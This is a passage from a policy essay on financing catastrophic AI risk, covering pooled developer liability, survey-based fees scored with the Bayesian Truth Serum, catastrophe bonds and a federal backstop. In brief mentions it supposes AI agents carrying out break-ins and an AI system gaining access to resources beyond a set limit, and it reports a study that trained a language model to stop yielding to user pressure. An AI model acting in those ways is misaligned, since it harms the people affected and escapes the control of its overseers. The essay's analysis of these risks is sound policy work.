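A narrower rule would charge only developers involved in the accident. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make developers in the "chain of development" of a harmful AI model jointly liable and let them divide the cost by how much each contributed to the harm. Victims could claim the missing $35 billion from another company if the bankrupt developer had built its system on that company's model, but they would not recover it if the developer had built everything itself. This rule protects fewer victims than Friedman's, but a company that supplies a model can write inspection rights into its contract with the developer, while an unrelated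 rival has no such contract.

### Waiting for the first accident

Trout agrees that shared liability would make developers' common interest in safety more obvious, but doubts that it would be enough to make them act on it. He cites the nuclear industry, where Congress added retrospective premiums for operators in 1975, an arrangement very close to Friedman's idea. The operators didn't create a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

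This is a useful warning, but four years between the law and the accident is a short time in which to judge the law. The operators also had less at stake than AI developers would. Even today, the limit of $158 million per reactor is less than 1 percent of the $20 billion that one developer would owe in the example. If Devanney is right that operators founded INPO because they realised they were insuring each other, shared liability did eventually work, but only after the accident drew attention to it.

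Trout's explanation still seems plausible for AI, since in most years a developer would pay nothing and its managers may have more urgent things to think about. The break-ins of 2026 may have been a milder warning than Three Mile Island. By that September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body without the incentive of shared liability.

Trout's answer is compulsory insurance with premiums paid in advance. Friedman's scheme could also collect money in advance. According to NCIGF, the guaranty funds' national organisation, New York charges insurers before a failure, while every other state waits until afterwards. If the developer with $25 billion had a 3 percent chance of causing the $60 billion accident, its three rivals would pay $150 million, $300 million and $600 million a year towards its possible shortfall. Charges of that size would give the rivals a reason to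 complain every year. But a yearly charge, unlike a bill after the event, would require someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

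## Putting a price on private risk estimates with expert surveys and catastrophe bonds

A government could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by surveying a large number of well-informed people and paying them in a way that encourages honesty. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory scheme based on this idea in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a year before he proposed the developers' mutual.

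Under the 2024 plan, the federal government would indemnify developers by paying for disasters too large for any insurer. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of independent experts and the developers themselves. For example, respondents might estimate how likely a certain disaster is within a given time if someone trains a model of a given size. A developer that hadn't answered the latest survey couldn't train a new frontier model.

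Trout expects this to be cheaper than relying on officials to inspect developers. A developer could also keep its secrets by telling the government that a risk is high without describing the flaw that causes it.

Developers would pay the fee before anything went wrong, so unlike a pool's payments, it could also deter disasters that would leave no one to claim compensation. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster would add $1 billion to the cost of a training run.

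The weak point of Trout's fee is that it would rise with computing power. This is much the same flaw he criticises in the fees that nuclear operators paid for government indemnity, which rose only with a reactor's maximum power and gave operators no reason to run it carefully. Suppose the four developers each do one training run of the same size a year, and the survey estimates their average risk correctly. Each pays $400 million. If a riskier developer adopted the $250 million safety programme and the experts noticed, its fee would fall to $300 million. The $100 million saving, the same as in a pool with equal shares, is less than the programme's price, so the developer doesn't buy it.

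A separate question about each developer would raise the saving to $400 million, but only if the people answering could tell whether that developer had the programme.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The government can't pay experts for being right about a catastrophe that may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. In the notation of Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, slightly simplified, someone who chooses answer k scores

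ln(xₖ/yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ/xⱼ).

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who chose k, yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is this respondent's prediction for answer j. The weight α is positive. When α = 1, the scores add up to zero, so the budget balances.

The term before the plus sign is the answer score. It is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so respondents do best by predicting as accurately as they can.

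This encourages honest answers because people's own views are evidence about what others think. Someone who has seen alarming test results will expect more colleagues to be alarmed than someone who hasn't. Each respondent therefore expects their own view to be more common than the whole group predicts, so giving that view is the best way to earn a high answer score.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether a training run carries a 3 percent or a 1 percent chance of the $20 billion loss. If the evidence inside the industry is alarming, 60 percent of them privately favour "3 percent". If it is reassuring, only 20 percent do. Both cases are equally likely beforehand. A person who favours "3 percent" should think the evidence is 75 percent likely to be alarming and predict that half the group will say "3 percent", while a person who favours "1 percent" should predict that a third of the group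 will say "3 percent".

| | Alarming evidence | Reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "3 percent" | 60% | 20% |
| Average prediction of that share | 43% | 36% |
| Total score for "3 percent" | 0.32 | −0.78 |
| Total score for "1 percent" | −0.49 | 0.20 |

*Scores when everyone is honest and α = 1.*

Someone who favours "3 percent" expects an answer score of 0.11 from saying so and −0.19 from saying "1 percent". Someone who favours "1 percent" expects 0.05 from saying so and −0.28 from saying "3 percent". Both expect to score higher by answering honestly, although an honest person can still get a bad score.

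### The conditions for honesty

Honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest, under conditions that *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) and Mytsyk and colleagues set out:

- all respondents start with the same beliefs about how the answers might be distributed;
- anyone who holds a given view draws the same conclusions from it about the others;
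- respondents form their views independently, given the underlying evidence;
- people with different views expect different answers from the others;
- the group is large.

Respondents must also care only about their expected score. AI experts probably wouldn't share the same starting beliefs, as required. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and notes that survey data often show people starting from very different beliefs. Trout adds that respondents mustn't base their predictions on a recent survey of the same people, so he would bar participants from running their own surveys just beforehand.

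The condition about different expectations is the biggest problem for a pool. Suppose the question is about one developer, which has just discovered that its own security is poor. If this tells it nothing about what the other respondents have seen, it still thinks they are equally likely to have seen alarming or reassuring evidence. Its expected answer score is −0.12 for "3 percent" and −0.05 for "1 percent". A developer with excellent security has the same expected scores, so both do best by answering "1 percent". Like the bets on rivals' reports discussed earlier, the Truth Serum is much better at eliciting what developers know about shared dangers than what each knows about itself.

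### A developer's reason to understate risk

A developer that pays the fee also has a reason to lie. Suppose the fee is $200 million if everyone answers "1 percent" and $600 million if everyone answers "3 percent", and rises in proportion to the share of "3 percent" answers. With 100 answers, switching one from "3 percent" to "1 percent" lowers the fee by $4 million. A developer that favours "3 percent" loses 0.30 points by lying, so each point has to be worth more than $13 million to keep it honest.

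Trout suggests making the rewards much larger, but an honest independent expert with the worst score in the table would then owe about $10 million. Giving everyone $10 million in advance to cover this would cost about $1 billion a year, more than half of what the four developers would pay in fees. It would be much cheaper to raise the stakes only for developers, who could easily afford to lose $10 million.

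Large rewards therefore look workable as long as each developer has only a hundredth of the weight in the survey. But developers are included because they know more than the other respondents, and giving their answers more weight requires larger rewards for honesty. If the four developers together had half the weight, each could change its fee by $50 million, and a point would have to be worth $164 million.

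Trout also proposes ignoring a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee, which removes the direct reason to understate risk. If the question is about one company, this also discards the best-informed answer about it. And the developer's answer still affects its rivals' fees, so it may now want to exaggerate. With 100 respondents, one false "3 percent" would cost its three rivals about $12 million in total. Trout treats the wish to raise competitors' fees as useful, because it makes an agreement to understate risk harder to sustain. That seems right, but the scores would still have to deter exaggeration.

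He would also make the vast majority of respondents independent experts with no conflict of interest. This matters because answering honestly is a respondent's best strategy only if they expect most others to do the same. But independent experts haven't seen the developers' unpublished evidence, so if they were a large majority, the average answer would be honest but based mostly on public knowledge.

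Collusion is harder to deal with. If all four developers favour "3 percent" but agree to say "1 percent", each saves $16 million, and the $13 million point that deters a lone liar costs each of them only about $4 million. Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. But fines work best when there is an agreement to uncover, and four companies that answer the same survey every year and all want low fees might settle on low answers without discussing it.

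### What experiments have found

Most experiments on the Truth Serum have tested a simpler version, in which researchers told people that honest answers would earn them the most money but didn't explain the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly well. In one study, people donated 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77 percent when it was hypothetical. A group told that honesty would pay best said 47 percent. In another study, 40 percent voted for a real donation and 81 percent for a hypothetical one. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent, and it affected only women and inexperienced respondents.

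A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake wouldn't simply trust the government's assurance that honest answers score best. Its staff would work out the scoring, notice that this is true only if others are honest and the method's assumptions hold, and look for a better strategy. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Weaver and Prelec that asked people whether they recognised various names, some of them made up. In one version, the researchers gave no such assurance and only showed people their scores, and false claims of recognition still fell as the survey went on. Trout cites this work to support his plan but agrees that the method needs more testing.

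Mytsyk and colleagues trained a language model by trial and error to maximise its Truth Serum score on true-or-false questions while a user pressed it to agree with some view. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23 to 4 percent, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 percent. The improvement disappeared when they trained the model without the prediction score. This is good evidence that the formula can reward honesty, but the conditions were unusually favourable. All the respondents were samples from one model, so they shared their starting beliefs, and none had a fee to pay.

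The related method of *peer prediction* needs only one question. The organiser infers from each answer what the respondent expects another person to say, and pays for the accuracy of that forecast. This requires knowing everyone's starting beliefs. When Gao and colleagues tested a simple version with repeated rounds, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more honest. The experiment's task involved no effort, which favoured the flat fee, but regular surveys of the same few developers would give them a similar chance to learn to coordinate.

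Later schemes relax some of the assumptions. One variant of the Truth Serum works with as few as three respondents if there are only two possible answers, although it did not reduce the language model's tendency to give in. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that, when there are two possible answers, a method that pays more for matching someone on a rare answer does not require respondents to share starting beliefs. The organiser's running totals become accurate over many reports, even though some individual reports may be false.

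Another alternative, choice-matching, might suit AI better. Respondents answer a question nobody can check, such as the chance of a catastrophe, and one that can be checked soon, such as the number of serious break-ins by AI agents this year. Each person's pay depends on their own accuracy on the second question and on the accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer to the first. Someone who expects many break-ins therefore wants to be grouped with others who expect many. This works only if people think the two answers are related. In a Polish study that paired solar panels with reforestation, only 54 percent of respondents thought people willing to pay more for one would also pay more for the other.

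Lehmann concludes that governments and businesses shouldn't adopt any of these schemes yet. The evidence is sparse, and most of the schemes are too complicated for respondents to see how their answers affect their pay.

### Honest answers about events that almost never happen

These methods have a clear advantage for catastrophes because they pay experts immediately. As Lehmann points out, experts who will receive nothing after a global catastrophe have little reason to forecast it carefully. If their pay depends on the outcome, they care only about what they receive if nothing happens, so their best strategy is to report a probability of zero. The Truth Serum avoids this problem because its payments don't depend on the outcome.

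An incentive for honesty can only make people say what they believe, and honest experts can still be badly wrong, as the US government's 1975 estimate for reactor accidents suggests. Paying for effort might help. In an experiment Lehmann describes, people paid for matching their peers did more unpaid work to gather information than people paid a flat fee. For rare events, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against what happened. The combined forecast was useful because some people knew something about the events, but with AI catastrophes the whole group might be wrong in the same direction.

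The Truth Serum also requires people to choose from a list of answers. A list with only "1 percent" and "3 percent" is too crude for setting fees, and a long list would leave few respondents on each answer. Small differences in probability can change the fee a great deal. For a $10 trillion disaster, the fair fee is $1 billion if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and $100 million if it is 1 in 100,000, and few people could say with confidence which probability is closer to the truth.

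### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use the fees partly to fund safety research through quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they find most useful, and the government adds more to projects with more contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. The research project described earlier costs $300 million and saves each of the four developers $100 million a year. If each contributes $18.75 million, or $75 million together, the total funding is (4 × √18.75)² = $300 million, of which the government pays $225 million. If one developer contributes the whole $75 million, the government adds nothing.

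The method needs protection against developers that pose as several contributors or agree to fund each other's projects. Money spent on research is also no longer available for victims, so the government would have to pay the indemnity from taxes after a disaster.

### Bonds that investors lose after a disaster

A catastrophe bond sets money aside for a disaster before it happens. Reti and Weil propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that AI developers issue these bonds, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti has a commercial interest because he runs a startup that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile, *Daniel Reti*.

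Investors pay for the bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly *coupon*, much like an insurance premium. If an event defined in the contract, the *trigger*, occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Otherwise investors get their money back when the bond ends. Because investors pay upfront, their bankruptcy can't prevent a payout, as a rival's could in a pool.

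The coupon has to cover the expected loss plus a reward for taking the risk. If p is the yearly chance of losing everything and m is the reward as a multiple of the expected loss, the coupon is

p + mp.

Reti and Weil report multiples of roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds and expect 4 to 6 for AI, because the risk is new and uncertain. With a 1 percent chance of total loss, the coupon is therefore between 5 and 7 percent. A safer developer that covered its whole $20 billion loss with such bonds would pay $1.0–1.4 billion a year, although its expected loss is only $200 million. As calculated earlier, it would be willing to pay at most $276 million, a coupon of about 1.4 percent, so bonds at these prices are a poor substitute for a pool.

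### Setting shares from bond prices

A small bond might still help to price a large pool. Suppose each of the four developers issues a $100 million bond with the same trigger, and investors demand a multiple of 5. The coupons are 6 percent for the safer developers and 18 percent for the riskier ones. The pool could set each member's share of any loss as

own coupon / sum of all four coupons.

The safer developers would each pay one-eighth and the riskier ones three-eighths, which are their fair shares. As long as the multiple is the same for everyone, it cancels out of the formula, so the shares can be calculated without knowing it.

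Investors could demand a multiple of 7 from a safer developer that publishes very little about its safety. Its coupon would then be 8 percent, and its share of a $20 billion loss would rise from $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion. The developer would be paying for its secrecy as well as its risk, which might encourage it to publish more.

Basing large payments on small bonds also invites manipulation. A riskier developer could pay a friendly fund $12 million a year to accept a coupon of 6 percent on its bond instead of 18. This would cut the developer's share of the pool's losses from three-eighths to one-sixth, saving it an average of $333 million a year. The pool would have to ban such arrangements and use bonds that many independent investors trade.

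### What the investors can't see

Investors would know less about a developer's safety than the developer does. Reti and Weil would address this with independent audits and a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon based on its safety practices. But the coupon would then partly reflect the auditors' judgement, and a pool could use the same audits directly. Trout and colleagues argue for this reason that bonds can't replace safety standards, audits and underwriting. Investors with their own money at risk might add something by weighing several audits, but they can't price undisclosed evidence.

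Reti and Weil say that even a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers had assumed. But it might also mean that investors didn't know the risk and didn't want to guess.

It is also hard to choose the trigger, the event that makes the bond pay out. Payment after a court judgment would match the real loss closely but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might have little to do with the damage. Suppose a safer developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster, and the bond pays out in 70 percent of those disasters but also pays by mistake in 0.5 percent of years. Investors then charge for a 1.2 percent yearly chance of loss, yet 30 percent of disasters go uncovered. Leung and colleagues say that no bond market for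 AI has formed because nobody has found an accepted trigger. A model's withdrawal or an outage at its provider, they say, may not track insured losses. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

The bonds could also have a trigger based on losses across the whole industry, which would avoid arguments over who was responsible. But this trigger would be useless for setting each developer's share, because the bonds of a careful and a careless developer would pay out on the same day.

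The market would be small at first. Reti and Weil assume that five developers each pay $10 million a year, which would support roughly $350–500 million of collateral at coupons of 10 to 14 percent. They think this could grow to $3–5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only a quarter of the loss in the four-developer example. In cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover, according to Trout and colleagues. An AI disaster would probably also lower AI share prices, so investors who owned both the bonds and the shares would lose money on both. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but others would ask for a higher coupon or not invest.

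### A federal layer above the pool

If neither developers nor investors can cover the largest losses, that leaves the government. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on the nuclear industry's. Developers and private insurers would bear about the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS took these rough figures from Trout and colleagues.

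Suppose the pool's limit is $20 billion. In a $50 billion disaster, the first layer would pay $0.5 billion, the four developers $5 billion each and the government $29.5 billion. Knowing the most they could owe might make members more willing to join. But in the $20 billion accident used in the examples, the government would pay nothing, and the members would still have to divide $19.5 billion fairly.

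CSIS wants the law to define the trigger in advance, including what counts as a model failure, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack. The companies settled the $1.4 billion case only in January 2024. CSIS also sees limits to the nuclear comparison, because reactors are few and in known places, while one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. This is a bigger problem for insurers of those businesses than for a pool that covers only what developers owe.

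Congress would prepare the federal backstop now but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. Leung and colleagues think a federal backstop has the most capacity of any option but the weakest political prospects, because no large AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act.

Some of the data could come from an exercise like the one the government already runs for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario and requires insurers to estimate what they would have to pay (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). One scenario involving nuclear plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs only $4–7 million a year, and Carpenter et al. propose a similar one for AI. Its estimates would show how much a disaster might cost but not how likely it is, so they could replace only the part of Trout's plan that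 he gives to a government agency.

In return for promising to pay for catastrophes, a government could set security requirements and ask for greater transparency and payments in advance, as Trout and colleagues mention. The terrorism programme also recovers some or all of its costs afterwards through surcharges on insurance premiums, which work like retrospective premiums.

The most useful condition for a pool would be access to what developers keep private. CSIS recommends licensed "independent verification organisations", an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the CSIS report. A draft bill that members of Congress released in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire one within a year of the law passing and again every six months. Developers would have to show it unredacted material, subject to trade-secret protections, and could face fines of up to $1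 million per violation per day. Concealing one violation for a year could cost a developer up to $365 million, slightly less than the $400 million difference between the fair contributions of a riskier and a safer developer, so the fine alone might not stop a developer from hiding a serious weakness.

The government could also require developers to report incidents promptly. CSIS notes that Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and it suggests that a federal law protect such reports from use in lawsuits. That would make developers less afraid to report, but they still couldn't report incidents they hadn't noticed.

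Threatening to withhold the backstop would be a weak way to enforce these conditions, because a developer that refused them could reasonably expect a rescue anyway. The government would have to make the conditions compulsory, as it does for nuclear operators through their licences.
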